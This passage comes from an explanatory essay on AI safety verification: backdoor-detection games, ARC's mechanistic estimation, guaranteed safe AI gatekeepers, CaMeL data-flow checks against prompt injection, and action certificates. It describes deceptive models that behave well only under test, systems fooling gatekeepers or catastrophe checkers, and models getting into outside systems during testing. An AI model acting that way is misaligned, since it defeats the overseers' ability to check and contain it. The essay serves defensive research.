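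A random input rarely gets that deep in the normal tree. If no path checks the same bit twice, the chance of reaching a given leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1/2^30. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf that deep is therefore less than one in a million. The trigger is random too, so if it reaches such a leaf, the tree is almost certainly the backdoored one. A defender who rejects at depth 30 or more will make a mistake less than once in a million games.

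This defence works by examining how the tree computes its answer. A similar idea for formulas would be to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found an example in which this fails:

```
normal:      x4 and x3
backdoored:  (((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2) or (x4 and x3)) and x3
```

These formulas differ only when x1, x2 and x3 are true and x4 is false. In longer versions with n variables, the trigger is one input in 2^n. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of input values at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate behaves unusually. The defender would have to rewrite the formula first. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for all formulas of polynomial size.

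The game leaves out an important feature of deceptive alignment. The attacker has to accept a random trigger, whereas a real system's uncooperative behaviour would depend on its architecture and training. Christiano and colleagues are also wary of defences that relearn the function, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for defences like the one for decision trees, but know of few examples.

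### Explanations found alongside training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use information about how a model was trained instead of restricting the model's design. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of its researchers, describes the intended steps. One program monitors training and records the structure that each step adds to the model. Another program, the estimator, uses this record and the model's weights to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers then train the model to reduce the estimate. The first program records the structure during training because, according to the account, obfuscation may make it impossible to recover from the finished weights.

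The estimator uses the record as an explanation. People don't have to understand it, and it may be as large and unreadable as the model itself.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how an explanation could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the estimator can multiply their probabilities to get one in 10^18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million tests, while estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10^18.

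The estimator must be "mechanistic", which roughly means it may never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an analysis of a model's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but the model returns 1 on a hundred tested inputs out of 2^n. An ordinary statistician would estimate an average close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because nothing in the structure connects the tested inputs to the others. Passing a hundred tests would therefore have almost no effect on the estimate for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

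ARC conjectures that such estimators can always do at least as well as random testing in about the same computing time, if they have a suitable explanation at most a constant factor longer than the model. The explanation could just contain the answer, so the estimator has to answer randomly chosen questions about the model. In another version of the conjecture, a program finds the explanation in about the time that training takes. If finding the explanation took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

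Unlike a proof in proof-carrying code, the explanation doesn't have to be verifiable. ARC gives the example of a training program that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. A program that monitored the training can report the high average but has no short way to prove it from the weights, so the estimator has to use the report without verifying it. The program that writes the explanation is therefore part of the trusted base. This may be acceptable for developers who train their own model, but it offers little protection to someone who gets a model and its explanation from a stranger.

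### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan can work only if suitable explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a version of this idea as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs.

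A reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each would have a chance of about 1/2^n of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2^n of them to do so. The probability that none would is about e^(−2^n), or roughly 10^(−445) for n = 10.

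Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some reason that can be written down briefly. More precisely, there is a verifier V, an algorithm that takes a circuit and an advice string, runs in polynomial time and meets two conditions:

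- For every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit always returns 1, but dropped it partly because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs without using the advice. Property P avoids this problem because a violation may be too rare to find by testing.

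### How the advice differs from a proof

| | Formal proof | Advice string |
|---|---|---|
| Does every circuit with the property have a short one? | Only if NP = coNP | Yes, if the conjecture is true |
| Can the verifier accept a circuit without the property? | No | Yes, but it accepts at most 1% of random circuits |

NP = coNP would mean that every true statement of the form "no input makes this circuit return 1" has a short proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt this. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Allowing V to accept some of these circuits makes the conjecture much weaker.

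ARC gives an example in which false acceptances are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. If an input ends in n zeros, only its middle n bits affect whether the output also does. Those bits have 2^n possible settings, each with about a 1/2^n chance of giving such an output. On average about one setting does, and the probability that none does, so that the circuit has property P, is about 37%. These circuits have P by chance, and no short string explains why. V must therefore accept the observation that the first n bits don't change, even though most circuits that fit this description lack the property.

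Unlike a type checker, which is sound but rejects some good programs, V would accept every good circuit when given the right advice, but also some bad ones. The conjecture is therefore unsuitable as a safety guarantee by itself. We can also infer little about trained networks from a limit on false acceptances among random circuits, because trained networks are far from random. The conjecture matters to ARC mainly as a test of whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation. ARC says a refutation might lead it to change its research direction, unless the conjecture failed for an uninteresting technical reason.

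The conjecture appears to remain open. ARC thinks it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance. Jacob Hilton of ARC adds that if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had property P, having it would no longer count as an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

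*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing random circuits with wide random neural networks. They prove that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 on normally distributed inputs. Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, meets both conditions, but ordinary relu does not.

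### Estimates for random networks

The clearest progress so far is on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP (a plain network of layers, without attention) on normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them. Their method computes statistics of each layer's values from the statistics of the previous layer.

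The earlier network with two neurons, which computes y = relu(x) + relu(−x), shows how this works. If x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, each neuron averages about 0.40, so y averages about 0.80. To continue through another relu, we would also need the variance of y. Treating the two neurons as independent gives 0.68, but the true variance is 0.36, because one neuron is always 0 when the other is positive. The method therefore also uses statistics called cumulants to track how neurons vary together, first in pairs and then, for greater accuracy, in larger groups.

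Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers of width n, their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than random sampling. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, but in tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, their methods also beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation.

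The advantage is larger for rare events. Random testing with N samples reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than 1 in N. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar number of arithmetic operations, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1 in N with an error of under 30%. However, the unoptimised programs often took longer to run than sampling.

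### What remains unsolved for trained networks

These methods rely on the weights being random. Training can create strong relationships among large groups of neurons, which the methods would normally ignore. Every network starts with random weights, so ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The harder part is to update an explanation at each training step so that it identifies which relationships the estimator should track. By the end of 2025, ARC had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained, but had not solved even that case.

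The 2026 account acknowledges that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and no complete method for writing down structure. ARC also doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and the account says that continued failure to find good examples "will be a huge red flag". Meanwhile, ARC has started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

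With real data, the estimator has to take some facts about the world as given. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of such facts, and no analysis of its weights can explain them. But if the estimator also took "the model behaves well when asked" as a fact about the data, it would miss deception. ARC proposes learning about the data from samples while analysing the model only mechanistically. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped nature to do so. ARC has spent little time on this problem.

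The plan also needs a program that recognises catastrophes, much like the judge function that Melo and colleagues assume. A system more capable than this program might find ways to fool it. Even a perfect estimate would give the probability of catastrophe only for a particular distribution of inputs, so it could miss catastrophes on inputs outside that distribution. ARC suggests also searching for distributions on which catastrophes are more likely, which would help but would not give a worst-case guarantee.

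In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. The backdoored circuits show why the second bet is risky, since an attacker can build one quickly but a defender without the key has no efficient way to find the trigger. ARC hopes that training leaves a record that works like the key. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

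## Restricting what an AI system may output instead of the system itself

The Alignment Research Center's plan requires an explanation of how a trained model works. Other researchers leave the model unexamined and let it act only through outputs that a checker has approved. Proof-carrying code applies this approach to programs, and the masked program of Melo and colleagues applies it to outputs. But Melo and colleagues did not resolve how to judge an output whose effects depend on the rest of the world.

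### Proofs as a condition for acting

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code to nearly everything a powerful AI system could use to do damage. A system that nobody understands could still recommend actions, but it would have to supply a proof that each one meets a specification. A small, reliable program would check the proof, since even a very intelligent system can't prove a false statement.

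Hardware would enforce the rule. A DNA synthesiser would make nothing without a proof of safety, and graphics processors would run only code that carries a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the rule first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. They don't expect the proven code to be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs, while people kept control of the specifications.

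They call this the only path to guaranteed control, because no system can do what is provably impossible. But a proof rules out an outcome only within a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. A capable system could exploit any difference between that description and the real world without invalidating the proof.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make that description an explicit part of the design. Their group of 17 includes Tegmark and Omohundro. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

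- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, a checker can only compare outputs with inputs. With one, it can consider consequences.

Suppose an AI system steers a warehouse robot, and a gatekeeper checks its commands ten times a second. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. In the world model, the robot drives at 1 metre per second and slows by 1 metre per second for every second it brakes, and people may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

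Braking from full speed takes one second. In that time the robot travels 0.5 metres and a person at most 2, so the robot can stop safely if everyone is more than 2.5 metres away. Driving on for another tenth of a second can shrink the distance by 0.3 metres. The gatekeeper therefore follows this rule:

```
if distance to nearest person > 2.8:
    carry out the AI system's command
else:
    brake
```

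Every command the gatekeeper allows leaves more than 2.5 metres, so the robot can always brake in time. This proves that the specification holds for every way of walking the world model permits. The AI system can be a neural network of any size, because the proof doesn't depend on it.

The world model here allows a whole set of human behaviours instead of predicting what people will do, and the proof must cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way in general. They doubt that any model could predict human behaviour accurately and still be readable.

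The strongest guarantee they consider is a full proof, but they also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. In some cases they would settle for an estimate of that limit that becomes exact with unlimited computing time. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider the guarantees strong only at levels 8 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom because it doesn't measure how much the testers have missed.

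### When the world model is wrong

Someone who runs at 4 metres per second can cover 4 metres while the robot brakes, so the robot may hit them if they start 3 metres away, even though the proof contains no mistake. If the designer allowed for sprinters who run at 10 metres per second, the robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within 11.6 metres, and it would hardly move in a busy warehouse. A cautious world model makes the gatekeeper reject more harmless commands, just as a cautious type checker rejects more correct programs.

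Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough at all. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proven to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least:

```
(1 - ε)^n
```

This limit falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. The robot's gatekeeper makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, so even if ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 75% chance of a day without a violation. The true chance is probably much higher, because most errors in the model would hurt nobody. But a guarantee of 99.9% per day would need an ε of about one in 290 million, and no proof can show that ε is that small. If errors are independent, one robot would have to work about 3,000 days without an error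 to establish it with 95% confidence. A large fleet could collect that much experience quickly, but the result would apply only to warehouses like those where the fleet had worked.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the worst scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be possible only if the world were predictable enough to model. This is a fair reply to the objection that an accurate model can't exist, but it doesn't show that people could inspect such a model, which might exist only inside the dangerous system.

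Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. That is true, and stating them openly lets other people criticise them. But real-world tests can reveal a problem that nobody thought of, such as the robot braking badly on a wet floor, whereas a proof depends on what the model assumes about floors.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more radical doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those limits. Physics is probably the smallest of the difficulties. They acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether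 a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

### Why harm is hard to specify

The robot's specification is short because it concerns one kind of accident. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

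Designers can replace harm with something easier to measure that usually tracks it, such as the number of complaints. But a system that searches hard for ways to reduce complaints may end up making it difficult to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem is particularly serious for a gatekeeper, because a capable model trying to get an output approved will look for gaps in the specification.

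Learning the specification from people's choices has a different weakness, which is that many sets of preferences fit the same choices. Someone who twice picks the cheaper of two flights may want to save money, or may have preferred the departure time both times. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data is often not enough to identify the right set of preferences.

They recommend starting with tasks for which people can write the specification. For a program that translates C code into Rust, the original program largely serves as the specification, since the translation should behave the same way. The world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Specifying a whole system instead of its parts can also help. For example, requiring that a car not hit anyone avoids having to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which nobody can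 do.

Other examples on their list show that the method still needs much more work. For an AI system that diagnoses illness, they give the specification as precise diagnosis and effective treatment, and the world model as a model of the human body and its environment. Someone would still have to formalise both. Even a narrow specification can leave out something important. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but that specification would let in a thief with a stolen password.

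Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree, which a person could then decide without having to foresee them. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should aim for. This is a good reason not to single out their approach for criticism, but mistakes in a specification may do more damage if people trust the result because it comes with a proof.

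Developers who can't write a specification often use a filter, usually another model trained to recognise harmful text. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested several language models with filters of limited computing power. More computation reduced the share of harmful outputs, but for every model the share levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a general limit, because they identified harm by keywords, which can misclassify both harmless and harmful answers.

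The theoretical argument concerns filters that select from a model's candidate answers. If a tenth of the model's answers to some question are harmful and the filter receives five independent ones, all five will be harmful about once in 100,000 times, and the filter can only pick one of them. A gatekeeper with a safe default, like the robot's brake, can reject all five, but it still needs a correct specification to identify them as harmful.

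### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into developing this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who was first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original aim was to show that AI could do economically valuable work, such as running energy networks or planning clinical trials, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

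The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. It redirected the money to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

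ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this turned out to be false. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, adds in the programme's updated thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices.

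Cybersecurity suits formal methods because its specifications can often be written without defining harm in general. But proving software secure is a different task from checking an AI system's actions against a model of the world. The programme ends in 2027, and although Ammann hopes to extend the work to power grids and medical devices, its strongest results will probably be about software and may provide little evidence about whether gatekeepers can make powerful AI safe.

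According to the updated thesis, as AI writes more of the proofs, the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions that people have to trust. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann leaves open how much AI can help if it turns out to be unreliable or misaligned.

### Plans with checked data flows

A checker doesn't need a model of the outside world if the specification concerns only where data goes. This is useful for AI agents that read files and send messages, because text in a file may influence the agent in ways its user didn't intend.

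CaMeL, a design from 2025, treats the language model as a black box and makes it write its plan as a program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program uses a restricted form of Python, and that the system checks each tool call against the origin of the data involved. A sandbox typically controls only whether an agent may send email at all.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a summary of some meeting notes. A model that has seen only this request, and not the notes, writes:

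```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = summarise(notes)
address = look_up(contacts, "Bob")
send_email(address, summary)
```

A checker can go through the plan before it runs and record what each value depends on. A result depends on everything that its inputs depend on:

| Value | Depends on |
|---|---|
| `notes` | The request, the file |
| `summary` | The request, the file |
| `address` | The request, the contact list |

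A policy might allow the recipient of an email to depend only on the request and the contact list. This plan satisfies that policy because changes to the notes can affect the summary but not who receives it. The guarantee holds whatever model `summarise` uses, as long as that model can only return text. It doesn't cover the content of the summary, which may be wrong or misleading.

Suppose the third line took Bob's address from the notes instead:

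```
address = find_address(notes, "Bob")
```

The recipient would now depend on the file, and the checker would reject the plan even if the notes contained the right address. The checker also rejects some harmless plans, such as one that looks up the address in the contact list and then appends a part of the notes that is always empty.

A file can also affect a plan's actions through a condition. If a plan sends the email only when the notes contain the word "urgent", the notes determine whether Bob receives it, although they don't affect his address. To prevent this, a checker has to treat everything inside an `if` as dependent on its condition.

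Ordinary Python makes such dependencies hard to find. If `summarise` raises an error on some files, the rest of the plan doesn't run, so the file affects later actions without any visible `if`. Python programs can also inspect and change themselves while they run, so the text doesn't always show what a line will do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore recommends a smaller language for plans, with bounded loops and simple conditions. The language's designers could then enforce rules about data flow before a plan runs, just as Cedar's designers made access rules analysable in advance.

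Agents can't do some tasks this way. If a user asks an agent to carry out whatever a to-do list says, nobody can write the plan without reading the list, and the list then determines the actions. The agent can ask the user to approve each action, or the user can relax the policy. Relaxing the policy gives up some of the benefit, and so does asking for approval, since people who have to approve many actions may stop reading them carefully.

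### Certificates for individual actions

Even when a plan is acceptable, an agent may act on a record that contains a mistake. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) describes a gate that approves an action only if the action would be safe for every record that might be correct. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to approve a payment because a credit check returned a risk score of 0.46. The policy allows scores of up to 0.60 from a credit check but only 0.52 from a sanctions screening. The score may be off by up to 0.10 because it is out of date, and the label that names its source may be wrong.

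| Possible mistake | Worst score | Limit | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Source only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

Testing each kind of mistake separately would approve the payment. Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates don't guarantee safety when both mistakes occur together. Their gate checks the full range of scores for every possible source, so it sends this payment to a person for review. In their tests with one wrong label, there were only 8 to 18 sources and other labels to try.

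If the policy is a program with a simple enough form, the theorem covers the policy itself. When people have only examples of good decisions, the gate uses a trained network, often a 1-Lipschitz one, and the certificate covers only that network, which may have learned the wrong policy.

The certificate also covers only mistakes up to the declared size. Delattre and colleagues set the permitted error in the scores at the 95th percentile of the errors they measured after introducing faults, so about one in twenty of those errors was larger. The guarantee doesn't cover forged records or hacked data sources, and it holds only if the software that validates records works correctly. Delattre and colleagues didn't measure how often such double mistakes happen in real use.

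A gate that considers each action separately would still let an agent make a hundred transfers of $999. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives each action a precondition, which must hold before it, and a postcondition, which holds after it. For transfers these could be:

```
before transfer(amount):   spent + amount <= 1000
after transfer(amount):    spent has increased by amount
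```

If `spent` starts at 0, it can never exceed 1,000. The agent can transfer $999 once, but a second transfer of $999 fails the precondition. Lean checks each step and combines them into a certificate for the whole sequence.

Koomullil notes that the certificates prove only that an action meets its stated conditions, given the information the system supplied. Proving that a diagnosis is correct or a legal argument sound would require a formal description of the world.

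In a small experiment in a test environment with files, Koomullil's system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experiment introduced, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands. It blocked no harmless actions, but it missed its target of 95%. The other unsafe actions got through because the stated conditions didn't forbid them, not because of an error in Lean's checking. The system's records showed which conditions to extend, but the next unsafe action may be of a kind that the experiment didn't include. Koomullil works for a company that develops such systems, and nobody appears to have repeated the test independently.

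### Effects that bypass the checker

All these methods assume that the AI system can affect the world only through outputs that the checker sees. The running total of transfers is no use if the agent can also pay through a website. This assumption can fail in practice. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems during testing and training. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links these incidents to growing pressure for regulation.

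Keeping an agent inside its environment is a computer security problem that people can specify without defining harm. There is some evidence that verified software helps. Ammann reports that components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers in an American military research programme, including on a helicopter that carries people. One aim of ARIA's new projects is to contain AI agents.

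Verified software still depends on hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines they ran on. They would extend the proofs to processors, memory and sensors, and have devices erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with the hardware. That would make attacks harder, but each proof would again rely on a description of a physical object, and the object may have flaws its designers didn't know about.

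Containment also can't prevent harm from outputs that the checker approves. If a gatekeeper lets an AI system send text to people, the gatekeeper's proof covers what those people do next only if the world model includes them. A warehouse robot's designer can model people well enough by assuming a limit on how fast they walk. Nobody knows a comparably simple limit on how people might respond to a system that gives advice.
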